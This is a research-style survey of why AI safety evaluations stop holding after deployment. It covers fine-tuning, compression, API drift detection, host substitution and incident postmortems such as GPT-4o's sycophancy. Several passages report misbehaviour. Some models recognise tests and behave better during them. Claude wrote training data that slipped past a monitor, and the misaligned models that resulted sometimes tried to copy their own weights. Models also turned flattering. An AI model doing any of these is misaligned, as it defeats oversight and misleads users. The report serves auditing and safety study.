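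Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this theory to deployed models in general. Their method ignores harmless changes in the input and raises an alarm only when errors increase by more than a chosen tolerance. Before release, the evaluator calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate from a labelled sample. After release, the method updates a lower bound on the current rate with each new result, and raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the original upper bound plus the tolerance. Suppose doctors found 20 wrong doses in 1,000 draft letters before launch. The upper bound would be about 3%, so with a tolerance of 1 percentage point, the hospital would get an alarm once the lower bound rose above 4%.

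The version of the method that allows for gradual change tracks the average error rate since launch, which can hide a recent problem. If the letter-writer made errors in 2% of letters for a year and then in 8%, the average would take another six months to reach 4%, assuming a steady number of letters. The hospital would do better to restart the calculation regularly. The method also requires someone to check whether each sampled letter was correct, and doctors who only skim the drafts can't establish that.

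*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts these methods to language models. The test gives the same prompts to an approved version of a model and the current one, scores the answers for a behaviour such as toxicity, and uses a small neural network that learns which differences to bet on. In a trial on three open models, false alarms stayed below 5%. For one of the models, the test detected nearly 80% of the slightest changes within 2,000 prompts, and a few hundred prompts were enough for larger changes. The auditor can set a tolerance so that trivial changes don't raise an alarm. But the test can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger phrase. It also works only for behaviour that someone can score, and nobody has a reliable way to score deception.

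Average scores can also hide a fault in one part of a product. Zhou and colleagues tested a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Its answers matched those of human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category. Their method lets the auditor use earlier results to choose each new case and concentrate on apparent weak spots. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weak spot was could prove a failure with 15 to 25 cases.

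Passing a system takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can certify a pass before the auditor has used the full budget of cases set in advance, because the next case might reveal a fault. A pass also means little if the auditor is weak. In the simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed faulty systems. This asymmetry is useful for continuous audits because an auditor can suspend a certificate quickly but should need the full budget to renew it.

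Many companies use another language model, called a judge, to score answers, because human graders can't keep up. If the judge's developer updates it, scores can fall even though the product is unchanged. Li's remedy is to have the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Since those answers never change, any drift in their scores must come from the judge. In all 60 trials, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause after the judge's version changed. The full monitoring scheme cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer.

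An evaluator also needs a new baseline when the product switches models. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced one small language model with another. Setting the system's error threshold from fresh data for the new model kept the miss rate at 9.9%, just below the 10% target. When the old model's scores were reused, the miss rate rose to 16.4%.

Testing this much is affordable when answers are short and software can grade them. At Li's price of about $0.0016 per judgement, grading 5,100 answers from each of two versions every week would cost about $830 a year, not counting the cost of producing the answers. A doctor who spent two minutes on each answer would need about 150 hours to compare two versions once, with 2,300 prompts per version. Continuous evaluation is therefore much easier for refusals and formatting than for medical judgement or long tasks.

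### How a test loses its validity

All these calculations assume that the test prompts represent the way people use the model. Repeated use gradually undermines that assumption.

Leaked test prompts can hide a real change. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 1% to 2%, but the model has learned to refuse half of the test prompts because they appeared in its training data. The test will still show 1%, and adding more prompts from the same source won't reveal the increase.

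Developers can also tune a model to a test without training on the questions. If a developer tries 20 variants that each have a true failure rate of 1%, and their chance errors are independent, the best will probably fail about 0.6% of the prompts on a 2,300-prompt test. That apparent improvement comes from chance, and the chosen variant would fail about 1% of the prompts on a fresh test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming.

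Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep private test sets under controlled access. This slows leakage, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still log every prompt an auditor sends. Replacing the prompts regularly is safer, but the new scores are then not directly comparable with earlier ones. An auditor can solve this by running the old and new versions of the model on the new prompts, so developers should keep audited versions available to auditors after they stop selling them.

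A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which makes it look safer than it is. Developers' system cards from 2026 describe models that show signs of recognising evaluations. If a model answers harmfully 2% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the test prompts, the measured rate will be 0.4%. A model that recognised every prompt could pass 30,000 in a row, but the rule of three would then apply only to its behaviour under test. Kaur adds that if all the answers follow from one decision to behave well during tests, the trials are not independent, and even a huge number of them adds little information.

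More realistic prompts may help. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. But those requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

A test can also stop predicting real-world results. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) considers companies that release an update whenever it scores well, without a live trial. These companies stop collecting the outcomes that would show whether a better score still means a better product. Schultzberg proposes putting a random share of the approved updates through a live trial anyway. Schultzberg found only a weak link between test scores and real outcomes in 183 past experiments from the media site Upworthy,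 and the proposed rule would have sent every change to a live trial.

The hospital could similarly have a pharmacist check a random sample of finished letters each month, whatever the model's test scores. The model wrote these letters in ordinary use, so it had no test to detect, and they concern current patients. But random samples rarely include severe misuse, so these checks can't replace testing the model with deliberate attacks.

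## Experiments on models modified after evaluation

Researchers can measure the effect of a single change by making it to a model with known test results and repeating the tests. Most of these experiments measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, because software can score refusals cheaply.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of innocuous questions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average.

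In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two newer models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the same two collections. They sent each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and measured harmful compliance, the share of requests it fulfilled. Compliance rose substantially in every case. They also repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance details of the training. In the most extreme case, the model from one run fulfilled 73% of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%. When they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less. This suggests that new material in the data, rather than the training procedure, causes most of the increase.

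More specialised data can have the same effect. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant much like the hospital's letter-writer, fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* used real customer-service messages about bookings, and found the worst results when the messages contained personal information. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the general models they were based on.

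| Study | Starting model | Fine-tuned on | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTune* | Llama-3.2-3B | 8,000 consultations | Harmful requests refused | 87.0% | 57.5% |
| *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* | Open models with up to 8 billion weights | 5,000 pairs of booking messages | Strong refusals, on average | 42.6% | Below 10% |
| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-8B | Medical material | Safety score | 5.60 | 4.50 |
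| *JMedEthicBench* | Qwen3-32B | Medical material | Safety score | 6.40 | 4.85 |

The clinical assistant's score on medical questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a firm that tested only its medical knowledge would have noticed little change. A repair that took about three seconds to apply brought refusals back up to 72.0%. An uncalibrated version of the same repair cut refusals to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%, so a model needs to be retested after a repair.

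Fine-tuning can also damage clinical behaviour. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six measures tested, including how the models handled contradictory information and whether they treated demographic groups fairly.

Other results are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base models, while three others were less safe. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that many improved on some safety tests and got worse on others. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual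 Fine-Tuning* trained Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on harmless data in nine languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose as much as fourfold in some settings, and the effect depended on the languages of both the training data and the test.

Some of the disagreement may come from the tests themselves. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer harmful requests incoherently and that automated judges score such answers unreliably. Their conclusions about fine-tuning depended on which benchmark and judge they used. A hospital therefore can't assume either that fine-tuning has made its model less safe or that the old safety results still apply.

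### Harmful data and the limits of screening

Deliberately harmful data has larger effects. Fraser and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama 2 chat models went from refusing every unsafe instruction to refusing about 1%, and another in which 340 examples were enough to remove GPT-4's safeguards. They also describe emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. In the original case, a model trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

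*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced the effect in models with only 0.5 billion weights. It also produced the effect by training a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of a common method that adds a few trainable weights to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. Small changes can also reverse the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

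Companies that offer fine-tuning often screen the training data first. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this defence at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write data that would misalign a small research model, and let it practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. After enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the monitor and still misaligned the model. Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, reports that the researchers reproduced the effect in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. In a few tests, the resulting models tried to copy their own weights.

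The experiment was deliberately one-sided, because Claude had access to the monitor and was told to beat it. Anthropic also has other defences and never deployed the misaligned models. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary firm's data would cause such harm, but it shows that data can pass a screen and still produce a dangerous model.

Removing suspicious examples from ordinary data also has uncertain benefits. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed such examples from UltraChat, a large public set of conversations. In most cases the resulting models did better on multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour but little better in open-ended conversations. If a data screen finds nothing suspicious, an auditor can therefore expect fewer problems but should still test the trained model.

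### Compression

Companies often check a quantized (compressed) model's quality first and its safety later, if at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether quality scores are a reliable guide to safety, using 45 quantized versions of six open models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine versions, quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8.5, so a host that checked only quality would have preferred it to the original.

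The degree of compression didn't explain the difference. Three of the methods store each weight in roughly four bits. With one of them, the refusal rate, as graded by a language model, never changed by more than 3 points, but with the other two it changed by as much as 51 and 57 points. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) notes that earlier audits disagreed even about whether compression raised or lowered refusals, depending on the model and method.

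An unchanged refusal rate can also hide changes in individual answers. To detect these changes, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measures the share of previously refused prompts that a model answers after compression of the working memory it uses while writing an answer. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 prompts both before and after compression, but now answers 12 that it used to refuse and refuses 12 that it used to answer. Its refusal rate is still 60%, although it now answers a fifth of the prompts it originally refused.

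A modifier can cause similar problems without altering the model's weights. Some products save money by compressing long inputs before the model processes them. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), compression reduced one Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 62.8% to 10.9%. A different compression method reduced a newer version's rate from 20.5% to 9.0%. Both models still answered nearly all harmless prompts, so ordinary users would have had little reason to complain.

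### Instructions, computing time and tools

Settings can affect a model's safety even when its weights and input stay the same. Fraser and colleagues changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased average harmful compliance in the Llama models but had no discernible effect on the Mistral models. They also cite research showing that the system prompt affects safety scores.

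The case for retesting a model after a change in computing time per answer rests more on argument than on experiments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that more computing per answer can dramatically alter a model's risks without any further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU's training-compute threshold doesn't address computing per answer. Both papers are policy analyses, and neither measures the effect on risk.

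To measure the effect of extra reasoning time, an evaluator would run the same weights on the same tasks at several reasoning settings and score ability and refusals at each. Extra time could help a model carry out a harmful request or recognise a disguised one. OpenAI's usual practice of testing safety at the lowest setting and ability at the highest doesn't separate these effects.

The experiments on fine-tuning and compression score only text, so adding tools requires different measurements. If the hospital connects its letter-writer to the pharmacy, an evaluator needs to count wrong orders as well as wrong sentences. A fall in refusals after fine-tuning doesn't measure the risk of wrong orders. Under Srivastava's rule for the refund agent, permission to operate ends as soon as the firm changes the tools. This is a sensible default until someone has tested the changed system.

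### Negative flips

An update can raise a model's average score and still make the model fail cases that the old version got right. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured these flips when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, both with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same tasks in the same way, much as the software firm would if its supplier released a new model. On school maths problems, the score rose from 24.5% to 33.1%, but 8.5% of the answers went from right to wrong, more than a third of those the old model had got right. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, the score barely moved, from 72.7% to 72.9%, while 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong and a similar share from wrong to right.

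Fewer answers flipped from right to wrong when the new model was much better. When Microsoft's Phi-2 replaced Phi-1.5, the HellaSwag score rose by 8 points and only 3.1% of the answers became newly wrong. An update that leaves the average score unchanged can therefore disrupt a product more than a major upgrade does.

This matters to the hospital because doctors learn where the letter-writer tends to fail. If an update fixes 20 mistakes on surgical letters and introduces 15 on heart medication, the average improves, but the doctors may be checking the wrong letters. Chishti and colleagues saw output formats break in a similar way when they moved between Claude versions. The prompt-by-prompt comparison that Miller recommends would also reveal flips if the hospital keeps the old answers to its dose test.

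Echterhoff and colleagues reduced the flips with extra training that uses the old model's answers where the new one is wrong. In the best case, this cut the HellaSwag flips from 10.3% to 6.1% and also raised the score. The method requires access to the weights of both models, so customers who use a closed model through an API can't apply it.

### From laboratory changes to commercial ones

Most of the experiments on refusals used small open models, which take little compute to retrain many times. Frontier models are far larger, and companies often put filters around them. A developer updating its own model can also add safety training and test the result before release. These experiments usually measure the damage before any such repair. Size alone may not protect a model, though. In *JMedEthicBench*, medical fine-tuning reduced the larger Qwen3 model's safety score by more than the smaller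 one's.

The choice of models can also exaggerate the effect. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) began with about 2,700 public models built from four small base models and kept 14 for its final evaluation. It favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some designed to be unsafe. Such a sample is useful for testing repairs, but its average is weak evidence about ordinary commercial products. The 100 models that Khan and colleagues studied are more representative of the market, and their results are less uniformly bad.

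The tests also bear little relation to the way many products are used. A doctor using a model to write discharge letters is unlikely to ask it how to make a bomb, so a large fall in refusals might never affect a patient, while a small rise in wrong doses could. Laboratory experiments can show that an old result is no longer reliable, but not what has changed for a product's users.

### How small a change can matter

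In theory, a single training step can invalidate an evaluation result. For example, suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weights are 1 and 1 in one copy, and 10 and 0.1 in another. Both copies return the input unchanged, so an evaluator can't distinguish them by asking questions. But one small training step on the same example changes the second copy's output about 50 times as much as the first's.

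Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a more general version. If W₁ and W₂ are two layers of weights, then

W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x

for any invertible matrix A. The outputs are identical, but the effect of further training depends on A. It follows that tests of a model's answers, however many, can't guarantee that it will stay safe after an update. Bakman and colleagues also built language models that passed standard tests of privacy, jailbreak resistance and honesty, then failed badly after one training step on harmless data.

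These models were trained specifically to fail in this way, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models are this fragile. But it does rule out a threshold below which weight changes are safe for every model.

### Cheap ways to predict the harm

If no change is too small to matter, an auditor needs something other than size to decide which changes need a full retest. Compute is a poor guide. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, far below the EU's one-third threshold.

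The size of the change to a model's weights is also a poor guide to whether the model has become less safe. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a harmless fine-tune raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 percentage points, while two random changes of the same size had no detectable effect. The direction of the change evidently mattered more than its size. Good performance on the new task doesn't show that safeguards are intact either. Another fine-tune in the same study improved the model's summaries, but the rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. *SPQR* (2025) found the same pattern in image generators, whose safeguards weakened while image quality held steady or improved.

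The training data is a better indicator of whether safeguards will last. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that safeguards lasted longer when the original safety-training data was less similar to the later fine-tuning data. However, a modifier can't make this comparison unless the developer shares its safety data.

Chen and colleagues tried to predict the harm before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, became clearly more common. The choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of model. When asked directly to predict the results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did about as well as chance. A better method used a language model to rate how strongly and broadly each dataset encouraged misbehaviour, then combined the ratings with past results in a simple formula.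 It was right about 70% of the time on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases.

The method is too inaccurate to replace testing. About 22% of the cases in the main test set were harmful. At that rate, if the method were 70% accurate on both harmful and harmless cases, it would catch about 15 of the 22 harmful fine-tunes in every 100, miss 7, and wrongly flag about 23 of the 78 harmless ones. Auditors could still use its forecasts to decide what to test first.

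Kadadekar's screen for compressed models compares the wording of refusals from the original and compressed versions. It flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 versions. Kadadekar calibrated the screen on these versions, so it would need fresh calibration elsewhere. It also requires sending the model harmful requests, which is most of the work of testing refusals directly.

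A short direct test is probably the best measure that takes little effort. The formula for comparing two versions gives about 33 prompts per version to detect a fall in refusals as large as the clinical assistant's, from 87.0% to 57.5%, and about 165 to detect a fall from 87% to 75%. The software firm could run such a test after every change to the weights, compression or input processing. If refusals fell noticeably, it would stop the release and run the full evaluation.

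A short test won't rule out rare failures, so the firm still needs to run the full evaluation on a schedule. It should also test each retrained model separately, because the same training recipe can give different results. For this reason, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) recommends treating the expected failure rate as a property of the whole recipe rather than of one finished model. For small fine-tuning jobs like those in the paper, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing, so an outside auditor's main difficulty is getting access to the models.

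## Changes observed in deployed models

Outsiders learn about changes in commercial models mainly by testing them through an API or by reading reports companies publish after something goes wrong. The tests give a rough idea of how often services change. The reports are fewer, but they explain what changed and why nobody caught the problem sooner.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known measurements come from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and submitted each answer to the site's automatic judge exactly as the model wrote it. The judge accepted 52% of the answers from the March version of GPT-4 and 10% of those from the June version.

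GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, 21% in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak added, the share fell from 78% to 31%. It gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March but only 22.1% in June. But its success rate on questions that required several Wikipedia searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. To check whether such differences were due to chance, Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion survey. Answers differed on 2.8% and 7.0% of the questions between runs of the same version, and on 27% between versions.

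The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of ability. The June version had put its code between triple quotation marks, which chat windows use to display code neatly, and the judge rejected anything that wasn't pure code. When a revised version of the study removed the extra text, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With only 50 problems, that rise could just about be due to chance, but the original fall from 52% to 10% is far too large to be explained that way.

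The essay also found that the study's maths test, judging whether numbers were prime, had used only primes. When tested on 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could tell the two kinds apart. The revised study used equal numbers of both kinds, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Both results may be right, because the essay's test left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas the study drew from all composites in its range, including many that are even or end in 5, which the March version could recognise.

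The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less to an auditor than the dispute suggests. GPT-4's code was no worse in June than in March, but a program that ran it automatically would have broken because the code now came with quotation marks around it. A few lines of software could remove the marks, but the March result no longer described the service.

The study is weaker evidence of silent change, because OpenAI had labelled the two versions by date and offered both. Chishti and colleagues nonetheless cite the fall to 10% as drift "without any version change". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a better example. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Chishti and colleagues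 also saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. They suspect a silent infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could explain the result equally well.

### Comparing samples of answers

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run the original and compare it with what a host sells. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models. They tested endpoints, each of which is one host's service for one model, as follows:

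1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as unfinished paragraphs from Wikipedia, and collect an average of ten answers to each from the endpoint.
2. Collect the same number of answers from the published weights, with the same settings.
3. Measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of answers.
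5. Repeat the calculation many times with two samples that both come from the published weights, to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

The distance is

D = S(R,R) + S(H,H) − 2 × S(R,H),

where R is the reference set, H is the host's set, and S is the average similarity between answers from the two sets in brackets. Suppose the reference answers match one another at 12% of positions, the host's answers match one another at 14%, and answers from different sets match at 10%. Then D is 0.06. If the host runs the original model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero.

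Many hosts store weights at half precision, which most customers accept. Gao and colleagues therefore flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision versions. In simulations, the test detected quantization and similar changes about 77% of the time.

Only the developer of a closed model can run it, but an auditor can compare the model's answers from different dates. *You've Changed* (2025) makes this comparison with a different statistical test and suggests that software developers share their samples through community-run observatories to spread the cost.

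### Tracking the probabilities of single words

Collecting hundreds of answers every hour is expensive, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, request only one token at a time. A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one, and some APIs report the 5 to 20 highest. Their program sends the letter "x" every hour and records the probabilities reported with the one-token reply.

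The figures fluctuate slightly even when the model is unchanged, partly because the host processes requests in batches of varying size. The program therefore averages 24 readings for each token and compares them with the next 24. It reports a change only if the difference exceeds a fixed minimum and is at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

A single letter is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities even for an unrelated prompt. In laboratory trials, the method could detect one step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting small adapters, which change the model much less.

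*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the words it outputs. Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, also report probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two words are almost equally probable as the first word of the answer. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same word, but on these prompts it alternates between two. After a tiny change to the weights, one of the two words stops appearing. The team found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 endpoints.

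### How many services had changed

| Method | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged | Cost | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of answers (Gao and colleagues) | 31, in summer 2024 | 11 | Under $1 per audit | Limit set at 1% |
| Word probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | 189, hourly for over four months | 29 | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Unknown for live services |
| Near-tied words (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | 53, daily for 23 days | 8 | $0.52 a year for hourly checks | Unknown for live services |

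With false alarms limited to 1%, fewer than one of the 31 Llama endpoints should be flagged by chance, so most of the 11 that were flagged did differ from Meta's weights. Some differed as much as a different model would. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses.

The two monitoring studies each flagged about 15% of their endpoints, but over very different periods. The 2025 study found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year, and the 2026 study's figures work out to about 2.4. The studies covered different endpoints and counted changes differently, so these rates are only roughly comparable. In the 2025 study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable, and none affected OpenAI's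 19 endpoints.

These changes are hard to confirm. When Chauvin and colleagues asked hosts about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 2026 study matched one of the eight changes it reported to a public notice. On 29 January, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion, so a customer who missed the notice would have been using a new model under the old name.

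### Dishonest resellers and honest hosts

Substitution is more blatant among unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models at prices or in places the developers don't offer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found one endpoint that charged the full price for GPT-5 but appeared to run GLM-4-9B, a small open model. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey of 17 resellers in which 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check.

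*KBF* (2026) identifies such swaps by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which a cheaper model tends to answer differently. In its trial, it detected all 155 substitutions and wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine services. With so few genuine services tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17% (95% confidence).

False accusations are a risk because honest hosts run the same model in different ways. A host's system prompt can change the wording of answers enough for a text comparison to report a different model. *AgentProv* avoids this by recording which tools a model uses instead of what it writes. *API-TAIL* (2026) compares a service with the claimed model under a range of legitimate settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints, so an auditor who tested 100 honest services could still accuse up to seven of them.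 It is also designed to catch hosts that substitute another model for only some requests. When a tenth of requests went to a substitute, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials.

A dishonest host could also easily recognise an auditor who sends the letter "x" every hour, and serve the genuine model only to that auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Hosts can also obstruct the cheapest tests unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

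### Why a detected change may not matter

These methods are so sensitive that many of the changes they detect may be harmless. An alarm could mean that the host has replaced the model or that it has switched to new chips. At one endpoint hosted by Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same, so the host seems to have changed only how its software displays tokens.

Even a large difference in wording is a fairly poor indicator of a difference in quality. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of services' outputs with the gap in their scores on a programming test, and found that the distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the gap. Some pairs wrote very different answers but were almost equally bad, because one service produced faulty code and the other produced gibberish.

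The absence of alarms is also weak evidence that a model hasn't changed. A host can shorten answers without changing their first word, and a test that compares only first words would miss this. A developer can also change the system prompt in its own chatbot without changing the API, and a test through the API won't detect it.

It makes sense to use a cheap monitor to decide when to run a more expensive test. The hospital's software firm could monitor its supplier's endpoint for at most a few dollars a year and repeat its dose and injection tests after each alarm. At one to three alarms a year, the repeat testing is manageable. The firm would also learn about changes that the host had not announced.

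### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as accuracy and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

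The new model did well on automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, which should have been only mildly reassuring, since people often enjoy flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the trial and released it.

OpenAI found the mistake through two days of monitoring and user feedback after the release. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for about five days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

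OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A rule that relied on the developer's own label for the update might therefore not have triggered an audit. A mandatory test of every update before release that included sycophancy would have had the best chance of catching the problem. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

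### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a different kind of failure, in which faults in the serving software made answers worse.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to spread work among the servers made this misrouting far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

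On 25 August, a misconfiguration began inserting stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into code. It affected Claude Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Around the same time, new code for choosing each word exposed an old compiler bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable word. Anthropic reverted the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

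Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, asked engineers to try the system, and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users had been reporting problems since early August, but the company couldn't tell their reports from the usual complaints until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

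An audit triggered by new weights would have missed all this. Only regular tests of the live service could have caught it, and detection would have been difficult at first. Suppose a model normally passes 90% of a test's prompts, and every misrouted request fails. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the formula for comparing two versions requires about 28,000 prompts to detect the drop in the pass rate. When 16% are misrouted, about 100 prompts are enough, or about 1,300 if only a quarter of the misrouted requests fail. A daily test of that size could have detected the problem around the end of August, several days before the fix.

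The auditor would also have had to test the right host. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004%. Tests through either service would almost certainly have missed the error. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

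Months later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began complaining that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. The API was unaffected, so the monitors that Chauvin and colleagues designed would not have detected these changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long delays were making the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, which Anthropic considered acceptable for the extra speed. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the decision on 7 April. Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted, but its checks had not missed the change, and the product had told users about it.

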